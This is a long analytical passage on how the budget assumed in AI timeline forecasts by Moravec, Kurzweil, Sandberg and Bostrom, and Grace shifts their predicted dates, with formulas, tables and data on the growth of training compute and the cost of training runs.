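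Growth in spending contributes little to Kurzweil's forecast. He has spending rise from $10^11 in 2005 to $10^12 in 2030, about 10% a year, and then stay at that level. Without the increase, the total for the mid-2040s would be 10^34 instead of 10^35. Price-performance has to improve by nine orders of magnitude between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. If that takes fifteen years, p is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, more than twice the rate his 2001 formula gives for 2000. At that rate, the tenfold rise in spending brings the forecast forward by less than two years.

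AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares all living brains with the computers built in one year rather than with all the computers in use. It thinks this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. The more serious problem is that it is unclear why a billion times human capacity should bring a Singularity when matching human capacity in the 2030s would not.

Even so, the argument includes a figure for world spending on computation, which the $1,000 forecasts lack. If the world spends $10^11 a year, a project that takes one ten-thousandth of it has $10 million. Kurzweil used world spending to measure society's total intelligence, but a budget of $1,000 to predict when a computer would match one brain.

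### One million dollars for an emulation

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells and connections function, and run the result as a simulation. Anders Sandberg, who had reviewed Moravec's paper in 1998, and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for this technology in 2008. They assumed a budget of $1 million and asked when it would buy enough computing if Moore's law continued unchanged.

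The computing required depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. Participants at the authors' workshop considered three levels of detail most plausible. A spiking neural network simulation tracks the pulses that neurons send one another. An electrophysiological simulation divides the cells into about 10^15 small compartments and calculates the electrical state of each. At 1,000 FLOP per compartment per time step and 10,000 time steps per second, this takes 10^22 FLOP/s. A metabolome simulation follows about a hundred chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments, which raises the total to 10^25 FLOP/s.

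| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date on the commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the price-performance of commodity computers (ordinary machines sold in large numbers) improved tenfold every 6.4 years, compared with every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The choice of trend shifts the forecast dates by 23 to 43 years, about as much as the choice between the least and most detailed simulation.

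The faster trend may partly reflect growing budgets. Sandberg and Bostrom took the 3.7 years from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that gives their speeds but not their prices. They attributed the fast growth partly to the rising number of processors in each machine. If buyers paid more for those extra processors, some of the growth came from higher spending, but Sandberg and Bostrom projected it forward as though it all came from falling prices. The trend would then be too steep for a project whose budget stays at $1 million.

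The supercomputer dates also have the wrong starting point for a $1 million budget. Sandberg and Bostrom priced Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, at about $100 million for 10^15 FLOP/s, so $1 million would buy 10^13 FLOP/s. That is five orders of magnitude less than a spiking neural network requires, and at 3.7 years per order, $1 million would not buy enough until about 2027. The 2019 date requires starting from 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, which is all of Roadrunner. The other two supercomputer dates fit the same starting point. The commodity dates do follow from $1 million, but the supercomputer dates appear to assume $100 million, the sum Bostrom had used in his 2000 postscript.

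A budget of that size would have been plausible. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation project would very likely have access to a Top500 supercomputer, since neuroscientists had already used several of the largest, and that it might share the cost with other users. Moravec had assumed the opposite ten years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion, which would bring the dates forward by 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 on the commodity trend. But this is also a fixed budget, and they didn't say when anyone might move from one budget to the other.

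Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the budget as uncertain. He simulated 100,000 futures and drew a budget for each at random between $1 million and $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely. He also drew the level of detail, the future course of computer prices, and the time researchers would need for scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives once the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready. Among the futures in which it arrives, the median date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080.

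In this model, a project that starts late in the century gets no more money, on average, than one that starts immediately. Sandberg recognised this as a weakness and suggested using data on real research funding and its trends. The results also indicate that a larger computing budget would help in the 56% of successful futures where hardware is the last thing to arrive. It would not bring the date forward in the rest, because researchers are still waiting for scanning or neuroscience when the computer becomes affordable.

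The model also distinguishes the first emulation from the first one cheap enough to compete with human workers. Sandberg thought an emulation would start to compete economically with a human worker at roughly $1 million. Since projects in his model can spend up to $1 billion on computing, the first emulation may cost up to a thousand times that much. Moravec's economic argument for a $1,000 budget doesn't account for projects that build an emulation before it can compete with human workers on cost.

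### Comparing hardware with a wage

In 2015 Grace supported her objection to Moravec's $1,000 figure with an hourly cost. If a $1,000 "brain" lasts about three years and does useful work for only forty hours a week, it works a little over 6,000 hours, at $0.16 an hour. Grace pointed out that it could earn at least several hundred times more than that, and she doubted that the machine's other costs would be large enough to make up the difference.

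Grace's own budget of $1 million, for a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years, makes sense if the computer runs day and night. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, worth $1.3 million at that wage, while forty hours a week would come to only about $300,000. Running day and night is a reasonable assumption, since a computer doesn't need sleep. On Grace's price trend, the cost of a $1 million computer would fall to $300,000 in only about two years.

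By the same reasoning, a forecaster can compare the hourly cost of brain-equivalent hardware with a wage, without assuming a purchase price. Grace estimated that running hardware with a speed of 1 FLOP/s for an hour cost about $10^-13 in 2015. Multiplying this by an estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP/s gives the hourly cost. Once the hardware costs less per hour than the worker, using it saves money, provided the software exists. Grace used a wage of $100 an hour for this comparison.

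| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Hardware cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | About 2009 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neural network | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

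Every row uses the same wage and the same price trend, so the 46-year spread comes entirely from different estimates of the brain's computing power. Grace concluded that the date falls somewhere in a half-century period that had already begun by 2015.

A wage is a better basis for a budget than the price of a personal computer, because it reflects what the machine's work is worth. But the budget is still fixed over time. A wage of $100 an hour, over the roughly 30,000 hours of running time that Grace's hardware prices imply, comes to $3 million per machine.

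An employer can also use the test to decide when to run one more copy of an existing AI. A company building the first one might pay far more than the value of a single worker, because it can spread the cost over every copy. Grace allows for this by saying that she expected someone to build an AI by the time the price fell to $1 million "at the latest", so her dates are an upper limit on the wait for affordable hardware.

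## How far does a fixed budget move the forecast date?

Raising the budget from $1,000 to $1 million brings the crossing date forward by roughly 10 to 15 years at the rates of hardware progress that Moravec and Kurzweil expected. At the slower rate that AI Impacts measured in the 2010s, the same change brings it forward by 30 to 48 years. A forecaster who also overlooks growth in the budget can predict a wait several times too long. The inputs come from published forecasts, but most of the results are new calculations that isolate the effect of the budget.

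### Adding growth to the formula

Suppose the budget starts at B0 and grows by b orders of magnitude a year, so that B(t) = B0 × 10^(b × t). A budget that grows tenfold in ten years has a b of 0.1, and a shrinking budget has a negative b. Price-performance still starts at P0 and grows by p orders of magnitude a year. The budget buys enough computing power after T years, when

B0 × 10^(b × T) × P0 × 10^(p × T) = R.

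Solving for T as before gives

T = log10(R / (B0 × P0)) / (p + b).

If b is zero, the formula reduces to the fixed-budget one. A forecaster can misjudge the budget by choosing the wrong B0 or by leaving out b, and these mistakes have different effects.

Take a forecaster who is right that the budget is constant but sets it too low. Subtracting the true wait from the forecast wait cancels R and P0, which leaves

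delay in years = log10(true budget / assumed budget) / p.

Now take a forecaster who has the right starting budget but doesn't let it grow. The gap at the start is the same either way, so dividing the forecast wait by the true wait cancels it and leaves

forecast wait / true wait = (p + b) / p.

Setting the budget too low delays the forecast date by the same number of years however much computing the brain turns out to need. Leaving out budget growth multiplies the wait, so the delay is longer when there is a larger gap between the computing needed and what the budget buys now.

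### Choosing too small a budget

Moravec's dates in *Mind Children* for a $10 million and a $1,000 computer imply a p of 0.2, so a budget ten times larger moves the forecast five years earlier. Three years later, in *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) put the improvement for most of the century at a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, p is 0.15 and the two dates would be about 27 years apart instead of 20.

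Grace's $1 million budget and Moravec's $1,000 budget differ by three orders of magnitude. At four years per order of magnitude, the formula gives a 12-year difference in the forecast date. It also reproduces the 11 and 19 years by which Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast dates became earlier when they raised their emulation budget from $1 million to $1 billion.

Some writers made the same conversion in the other direction, asking when a machine would become cheaper still. In the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, an AI that costs $1 million in 2020 costs $1,000 in 2030, so a thousandfold drop in price takes ten years. Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a brain's worth of computing would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. Each tenfold drop takes less than three years on average in his forecast, because he expected progress to keep accelerating.

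All of these forecasters knew how to convert a change in price into a change in date. They mostly used the conversion to estimate how soon AI would become cheap, and seldom to estimate how much sooner a buyer with a larger budget could have it.

### Leaving out growth

In 1991 Moravec judged the average computer to be a million times less capable than people at perception, movement and common sense. That is a gap of six orders of magnitude. With a fixed budget and a p of 0.2, it closes in 30 years. If the budget also grows 2.5-fold a year, b is about 0.4, and the gap closes in

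6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 10 years.

Assuming a fixed budget therefore makes the forecast wait three times as long as it would be if the budget grew. With Moravec's 1991 rate of 0.15, the wait is 40 years without budget growth and 11 years with it. The 2.5-fold budget growth rate is only an illustration, although spending on the largest AI projects did later grow very quickly.

The forecast date depends on how fast the budget for a single machine grows, which can differ greatly from the growth of spending on computers in general. A project whose budget grew only as fast as Kurzweil expected world spending on computation to grow would have a b of 0.04. At a p of 0.3, assuming a fixed budget for that project would make the forecast wait 13% too long.

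AI researchers' budgets shrank during the big freeze of 1960 to 1990, so b was negative. Moravec's figures give a p of about 0.17 and a b of about −0.13 for that period, which leaves growth of about 0.03 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a gap of six orders would take 180 years to close. If budgets fell exactly as fast as prices, p + b would be zero and the gap would never close.

Budget growth also makes disagreement about the brain's computing power matter less to the forecast date. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude. At a p of 0.2 and a fixed budget, the two ends of the range give dates 20 years apart. If the budget grows 2.5-fold a year, the dates are less than seven years apart.

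If a forecast both starts from too low a budget and ignores budget growth, the share of the error due to each mistake depends on which is corrected first. Suppose the forecast assumes a constant $1,000 and a gap of six orders of magnitude, while the true budget starts at $1 million and grows 2.5-fold a year. The forecast wait is 30 years and the true wait is five, so the error is 25 years. Correcting the starting budget first removes 15 years, and adding growth then removes another ten. Adding growth first removes 20 years, and correcting the starting budget then removes the other five.

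The formula also assumes that p and b are independent, which may not be true. In Kurzweil's 2001 model, spending more on computers makes them improve faster, so growth in b would also raise p. A commenter on *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum post, similarly thought that chipmakers would build more factories if AI developers paid for huge numbers of processors, and that the chips might not even become more expensive. That seems reasonable over several years, if manufacturers anticipate the demand. A sudden rise in demand could instead push prices up until the factories were ready, and a budget ten times as large would then buy less than ten times the computing.

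### Slower hardware makes the budget matter more

Both formulas have p in the denominator, so both errors grow when hardware progress slows. Moravec's later forecast is an example. Grace quotes him writing in 2009 that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990, that a home computer had reached about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. His target was 100 million MIPS, so the gap was four orders of magnitude, and he expected each to take five to seven and a half years. A budget of $1 million would have brought his date forward by 10 to 15 years in 1998, and by 15 to 22 years on the 2009 figures.

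Grace wrote in 2015 that she knew of no evidence for this slowdown, but her organisation, AI Impacts, found some two years later. Its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* assesses prices up to late 2017 and estimates that performance per dollar for the cheapest hardware was growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. The research focused on graphics chips (GPUs), which were the cheapest hardware. Theoretical top speeds and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia, showed growth of between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order in ten. As a check, the researchers used archived copies of a list of the most cost-effective GPUs from the benchmarking company Passmark. Near the top of that list, performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12.

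If computing power per dollar takes 10 to 16 years to grow tenfold, assuming a budget of $1,000 instead of $1 million delays the forecast date by 30 to 48 years. The table compares this delay with those at faster rates. The last column shows the factor by which a forecast overstates the wait if it ignores a budget that grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Rate of hardware progress | Years per order of magnitude | Years gained with $1 million instead of $1,000 | Forecast wait / true wait |
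|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1990s | 3.3 | 10 | 2.3 |
| AI Impacts, 25-year trend | 4 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Moravec, *Mind Children* | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Moravec, 1991 | 6.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| AI Impacts, 75-year trend | 8 | 24 | 4.2 |
| AI Impacts, Passmark list | 12 | 36 | 5.8 |
| AI Impacts, range for GPUs to 2017 | 10–16 | 30–48 | 5–7.4 |

A slowdown in hardware progress delays a fixed-budget forecast far more than one with a growing budget. If each order of magnitude takes 12 years instead of four, a gap of six orders takes 72 years to close on a fixed budget instead of 24. With a budget that grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 12 years instead of nine, because most of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending.

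The same slowdown, to 12 years per order of magnitude, would have moved Grace's own range for brain emulation from 2027–2055 to 2051–2135. An employer who paid $100,000 an hour instead of $100 could have run the least detailed emulation in 2015, if the software had existed.

It is less clear how much weight the slower rate deserves. Grace (2017) explained that very inaccurate data matter little on a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but could hide half an order of magnitude of progress over a few recent years. AI Impacts also warned that its researchers had looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes probably favour believable results. It added that the long-run trends use slightly different measures, which might explain part of the difference.

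The faster rate also has weak points. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* includes a Wikipedia series in which the price of computing falls tenfold every 3.9 years over 54 years, and roughly every three years after 1997. But the series has very little data before 1997, and its 2015 price is less than a tenth of any current price the researchers could find. Raising that price tenfold increases the time it takes prices to fall tenfold after 1997 from about three years to almost four.

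Other researchers also found a slowdown but dated it differently. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) concluded that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but that the decline had slowed only since the mid-2010s. AI Impacts found the same slow pace throughout 2011 to 2017. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* mentions several analyses with a doubling time of two to three years, at which the $1 million budget would move the forecast date by 20 to 30 years. The paper questions whether these figures predict the future, because an updated version of Kurzweil's chart shows the long trend continuing through 2023. Even with the shortest of these doubling times, the budget moves the date further than it did in Moravec's 1998 forecast.

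### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates with larger budgets

The next table recalculates two of the classic forecasts for budgets of up to $1 billion. It keeps each author's estimate of the brain's computing power and expectations about hardware prices, and changes only the budget. Neither author published the dates for the larger budgets.

The calculation for Moravec starts with 100 MIPS for $1,000 in 1997, and the table has a column for each of his two doubling times. Kurzweil's dates come from his 2001 formula and his estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

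| Budget | Moravec, doubling every 18 months | Moravec, doubling every year | Kurzweil, 2001 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2027 | 2017 | 2023 |
| $1 million | 2012 | 2007 | 2014 |
| $100 million | 2002 | 2000 | 2007 |
| $1 billion | 1997 | 1997 | 2003 |

On Moravec's figures, $1 billion would have bought a brain's worth of computing before he published his paper, so the whole wait until the 2020s comes from his view of what such a machine is worth. Kurzweil's computing requirement is 200 times higher than Moravec's, but a budget of $1 billion still moves his forecast 20 years earlier, to just two years after his essay.

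The larger budgets also make the price trend matter less. With $1,000, Moravec's date moves by ten years depending on whether computers double in power every year or every 18 months. With $1 million it moves by five years, and with $100 million by less than two, because prices don't have to fall as far before the budget buys enough computing power.

In Kurzweil's column, a budget of $1 million makes the forecast date slightly more than nine years earlier. He had estimated that a thousandfold increase in the brain's computing requirement would delay the date by about eight years. The two figures differ because prices fall faster over time on his curve. A larger budget moves the date into earlier years, when prices were falling more slowly, so each tenfold increase shifts it by more years. Without the saving he expected from neural networks, all of his dates would be about six years later.

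These calculations assume that a million times the money buys a million times the computing power. Prices at the time roughly support this. At $1,000 for 100 MIPS, $20 million buys 2 million MIPS, and Moravec wrote that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could do "a few million". But in his chapter on the same subject, he wrote that AI researchers' personal computers cost "a few thousand dollars". If 100 MIPS cost $3,000 in 1997, all his dates move about two years later.

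A later machine provides another check on the recalculated hardware dates. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. Ten such clusters would have cost $60 million and reached his 1998 estimate for the brain. At a p of 0.2, the same power would have cost $100 million in about 2003. The table gives 2002 or 2000, which is close to when people could have bought that much power. However, ten clusters are not the same as one fast computer, and the Virginia Tech machine was unusually cheap.

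The agreement between Moravec and Kurzweil is weaker evidence than it looks. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the list of sources for the price chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book, includes *Mind Children* and Moravec's table of processors. Any mistake in Moravec's data could therefore have affected both forecasts.

### Budgets that start growing late

Replacing a fixed budget with a constant growth rate can produce a worse forecast if growth starts late. Suppose that the budget stays the same for s years and then grows by b orders of magnitude a year. Falling prices close p × s orders of the gap before growth starts, and prices and money together close the rest. If G is the gap at the start, and prices alone haven't closed it by then, the wait is

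T = (G + b × s) / (p + b).

This example uses Moravec's starting point of 1997, a budget of $1,000 and a p of 0.2. If the budget stays at $1,000 until 2010 and then grows 2.5-fold a year, the crossing date is 2016. The gap of six orders of magnitude shrinks by 2.6 by 2010, and the other 3.4 take less than six more years. A forecast that assumes a fixed budget gives 2027, 11 years too late. One that assumes 2.5-fold growth from 1997 gives 2007, nine years too early and three years before the budget starts to grow. It has the budget reaching $10 million by 2007, whereas the budget that starts growing in 2010 is still under $200,000 in 2016.

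The best simple assumption depends on the size of the gap.

| Gap in 1997, in orders of magnitude | Fixed budget | Growth from 1997 | Growth from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2007 | 2000 | 2007 |
| 4 | 2017 | 2004 | 2012 |
| 6 | 2027 | 2007 | 2016 |
| 8 | 2037 | 2010 | 2019 |

For a gap of two orders of magnitude, the fixed budget gives exactly the right date, because falling prices close the gap before spending takes off. For a gap of eight, the forecast date is 18 years late. Averaging spending growth over the whole wait doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster would have to know the crossing date already to choose the right average. The constant b that gives the right date is 0.06 for a gap of four orders, 0.12 for six and 0.16 for eight.

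Budgets may also grow much faster than 2.5-fold a year once growth starts. *On AI and Compute* discusses an analysis by OpenAI in which the computing power behind the largest AI projects doubled every 3.5 months from 2012, or grew about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar grew four to twelve times more slowly, so most of the increase came from spending, with a b of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. If the budget in the example grew by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year from 2010, a gap of six orders would close in 2013 instead of 2016. Doubling b brings the date forward by only about two years because 13 years of the wait have passed before growth begins. Starting the slower growth in 2015 instead of 2010 would delay the date to 2019.

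A forecaster in 1998 would therefore have needed to predict both when budgets would start rising and how fast. Past spending on AI computers was little help with either, since it had fallen for thirty years.

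## Why did AI budgets not stay near the price of a personal computer?

A budget of $1,000 makes sense for a computer that does one person's work, but a developer pays for training once and can then sell the work of every copy of the model. A sensible training budget therefore depends on the combined value of all the copies. AI developers began to spend on that basis after 2012, and the cost of the largest training runs more than doubled every year from 2016 to 2023.

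### Paying once for every copy

Say that training costs F dollars, and that each copy does work worth v dollars and costs c dollars to run. With N copies, the training pays for itself if

N × (v − c) > F.

When Moravec asked in 1998 why anyone would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person, he in effect set N, the number of copies, to 1. In his model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year. If a copy does a year of that work on a $1,000 computer, a developer can spend up to $99,000 on training without losing money if it runs one copy, and up to $99 billion if it runs a million. Moravec's $1,000 is a value for c, the cost of running each copy, and doesn't limit F, the fixed cost of training.

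*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes the same cost structure in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, where the average cost falls as the developer sells more. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, developers commonly train a frontier model, one of the largest of its time, on tens of thousands of GPUs but need only a few dozen to run one instance of it. At the $10,000 that Carlsmith gave for a V100, a few dozen chips cost several hundred thousand dollars. So even the hardware needed just to run the AI costs closer to Grace's $1 million than to Moravec's $1,000.

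Epoch AI also models AI output as proportional to I × T^a, where T is the compute used to train a model and I is the compute used to run it. Doubling I runs twice as many copies, while raising T makes each copy more productive. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that a is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, in which case doubling both T and I gives four times the output. Under this formula, the best use of a fixed supply of compute is to put a fraction a / (1 + a) into training, which is half if a is 1. A developer that expects to run ten times as many copies should therefore use about ten times as much compute for training. Epoch AI warns that training and running compute can be traded against each other only over a few orders of magnitude. The formula also leaves out the fall in prices that would follow if AI output became plentiful.

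Competition is a bigger problem for the argument. A rival with an equally good model can push the price of a copy's work down towards c, and then the copies can't earn back the cost of training, however many there are. High fixed costs keep many rivals out, but Denain and Wu point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost. A developer's budget therefore depends on how much of the value it expects to keep.

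### Thirty years of learning on a $1,000 machine

A $1,000 machine is also a poor tool for training, even if it is as fast as a brain. At Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds,

10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations.

A $1,000 machine would need 30 years to perform 10^23 operations, about a third of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which Epoch AI puts at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the price of computation falls tenfold every five years, a buyer would finish sooner by waiting ten years, because $1,000 would then buy a machine a hundred times as fast, which could do the same work in under four months.

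A developer who doesn't want to wait buys many machines and runs them in parallel. About 130 machines, costing $130,000, would finish 10^23 operations in 90 days. People can't divide up their learning this way, and each person has to start from the beginning.

### From two graphics cards to a cluster

None of this explains why budgets started to rise when they did. Moravec's robot factories already relied on sharing the cost of training, yet the machines AI researchers used had got cheaper for thirty years. Developers also needed a reason to believe that more computing would produce better AI, and a way to make thousands of chips work on one problem.

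The estimate that the largest training runs grew tenfold a year comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It reported that the computation used in these runs had increased more than 300,000-fold since 2012, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. AI Impacts quotes the original doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later corrected to 3.4. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called this rate of growth "astoundingly fast".

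The trend comes from 15 well-known systems that used a lot of computation for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. OpenAI's researchers estimated the computation in one of two ways. If they knew a model's design, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed that chips reach in practice, usually a third. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the first method gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the second gives about 5 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase.

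AlexNet's developers trained it in five or six days on two gaming graphics cards, so a leading result in 2012 still came from roughly the sort of machine Moravec had in mind. Multiplying AlexNet's computation by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go-playing program at the other end of the trend. That is slightly more than the example's total for 30 years of computation by a human brain.

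In the text around its chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016 the large runs used 10 to 100, and splitting the data among more chips than that brought diminishing returns. New training methods and faster connections between chips then made it worthwhile to use many more, at least for some applications. Moravec had a similar problem in 1992, when his 4,096 processors spent too long passing data to one another.

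By 2018 the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. If the computer behind AlexNet cost a few thousand dollars, the purchase price had risen about a thousandfold, which accounts for three of the 5.5 orders of magnitude in the trend. Faster chips and longer runs would account for the rest. OpenAI thought training runs could grow further because companies used most of their neural-network computing to run models rather than train them, so they could switch existing chips to training or afford to buy far more.

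OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that the computation in training runs had doubled roughly every two years until 2012, which is about the rate of Moore's law. If training runs grow only as fast as computers get cheaper, the budget for each run stays about the same, so a fixed budget described this research fairly well for half a century. The finding is hard to reconcile with Moravec's claim that the computing power available to AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, since doubling every two years would have multiplied it by about 30,000. OpenAI considered its older estimates accurate only to an order of magnitude, but an error of that size is too small to explain the whole difference. OpenAI also counted only systems that learn, while Moravec was describing AI programs in general.

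### Slower growth after 2018

Growth in training compute slowed at about the time OpenAI published its trend. In 2024 Epoch AI analysed a much larger set of notable models, meaning those that were highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognised test. Their training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). For frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, it grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but about 4.2-fold a year after 2018.

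The 4.2-fold figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their computation to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate of growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's trend is steep partly because it ends with AlphaGo Zero. If the computation used in the largest runs had kept growing tenfold a year after that, the largest run in March 2023 would have used nearly 2,000 times as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month.

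Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Until about 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Experiments beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. If that is right, part of the early growth came from catching up with what institutions could already afford, and forecasters should not expect a budget to keep rising as fast as it did in its first few years.

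Epoch AI's growth rates predict the training compute of later models reasonably well. If compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3, the largest run would have reached 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. But a forecaster in 2020 would not have known which rate to use. In the data from before GPT-3, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3, and even over that period, threefold and sevenfold annual growth give predictions that differ by a factor of about ten.

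More recent figures are close to the same range. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Individual developers don't follow the trend exactly. OpenAI used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which Epoch AI describes as an exception. Developers have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025, so there may have been larger runs than Grok 4's.

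The next table shows how long some of these runs would take on one machine that performs 10^14 FLOP/s, about what $1,000 bought in 2023 according to Kurzweil's chart.

| Training run | Year | FLOP | Time on one $1,000 machine | Machines needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 1.4 hours | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 48 years | 190 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 95 years | 390 |
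| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 6,300 years | 26,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 years | 640,000 |

By this arithmetic, the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost $26 million. It actually cost far more, partly because chips don't run at their top speed and need servers and networking around them.

### The price of a training run

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated what developers paid to train 41 models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest at the time. They collected 142 purchase and rental prices for the chips.

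"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" counts the hardware cost of a training run as the value the hardware loses during the run, since the cluster is still worth something afterwards. It assumes that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year as better chips come out, so a year of use costs about 32% of the chip's value and a three-month run costs 8%. With networking and energy included, the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9).

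As a check, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the chip-hours of 36 training runs by what cloud companies charge to rent the chips. Costs came out about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate is less certain than this agreement suggests. Google doesn't sell the chips it designs for itself, so the researchers had to estimate what those chips cost. Leaving out the models trained on them raises the growth rate to about threefold a year.

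Growth of 2.4-fold a year is 0.38 orders of magnitude, against 0.14 for the price-performance of the chips. A forecaster in 2016 who expected falling prices alone to pay for larger runs would have made the wait

(0.14 + 0.38) / 0.14 = 3.7 times

too long, for as long as spending kept growing at that rate.

GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the study, at $40 million for the final training run. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, 800,000 times Moravec's $1,000. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the training cost at "more than" $100 million, but he may have been counting more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware for the whole development of GPT-4, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $90 million. They also found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models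 they examined in detail.

Some people in the industry expected costs to rise much faster. In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. Later estimates are lower. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million.

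By a similar calculation, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $850 million on H100s running at a third of their top speed and rented at $2 an hour. Rental prices come out about twice as high as the developer's own costs, so halving this figure gives an estimate of $425 million. The trend in Cottier and colleagues' data gives about $300 million for mid-2025, so spending on the largest known run had kept up with the trend or slightly exceeded it.

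### Spending, cheaper computing and longer runs

Epoch AI also found that since 2018 the number of chips in a training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, more chips account for about 41% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter.

Chips and time both cost money if the developer rents its hardware. Together they make the number of chip-hours grow

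1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6-fold a year.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a run grew 2.4- to 2.5-fold a year, which implies that the price of a chip-hour hardly changed. Chips got 1.41 times faster each year, so nearly all of that gain was a gain in price-performance. This rate also agrees with the 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (about 1.38-fold) that they assumed. On these figures, higher spending accounted for almost three quarters of the growth in training compute, and better price-performance accounted for the rest. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

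A developer that buys its hardware can get more computation from the same purchase by training for longer, paying only for the extra energy. It is uncertain how much of the growth came from longer runs. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase cost of the hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, and used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that training times grew only 1.2-fold a year. If those figures are right, most of the growth came from developers buying bigger and more expensive clusters.

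### From one run to a trillion dollars

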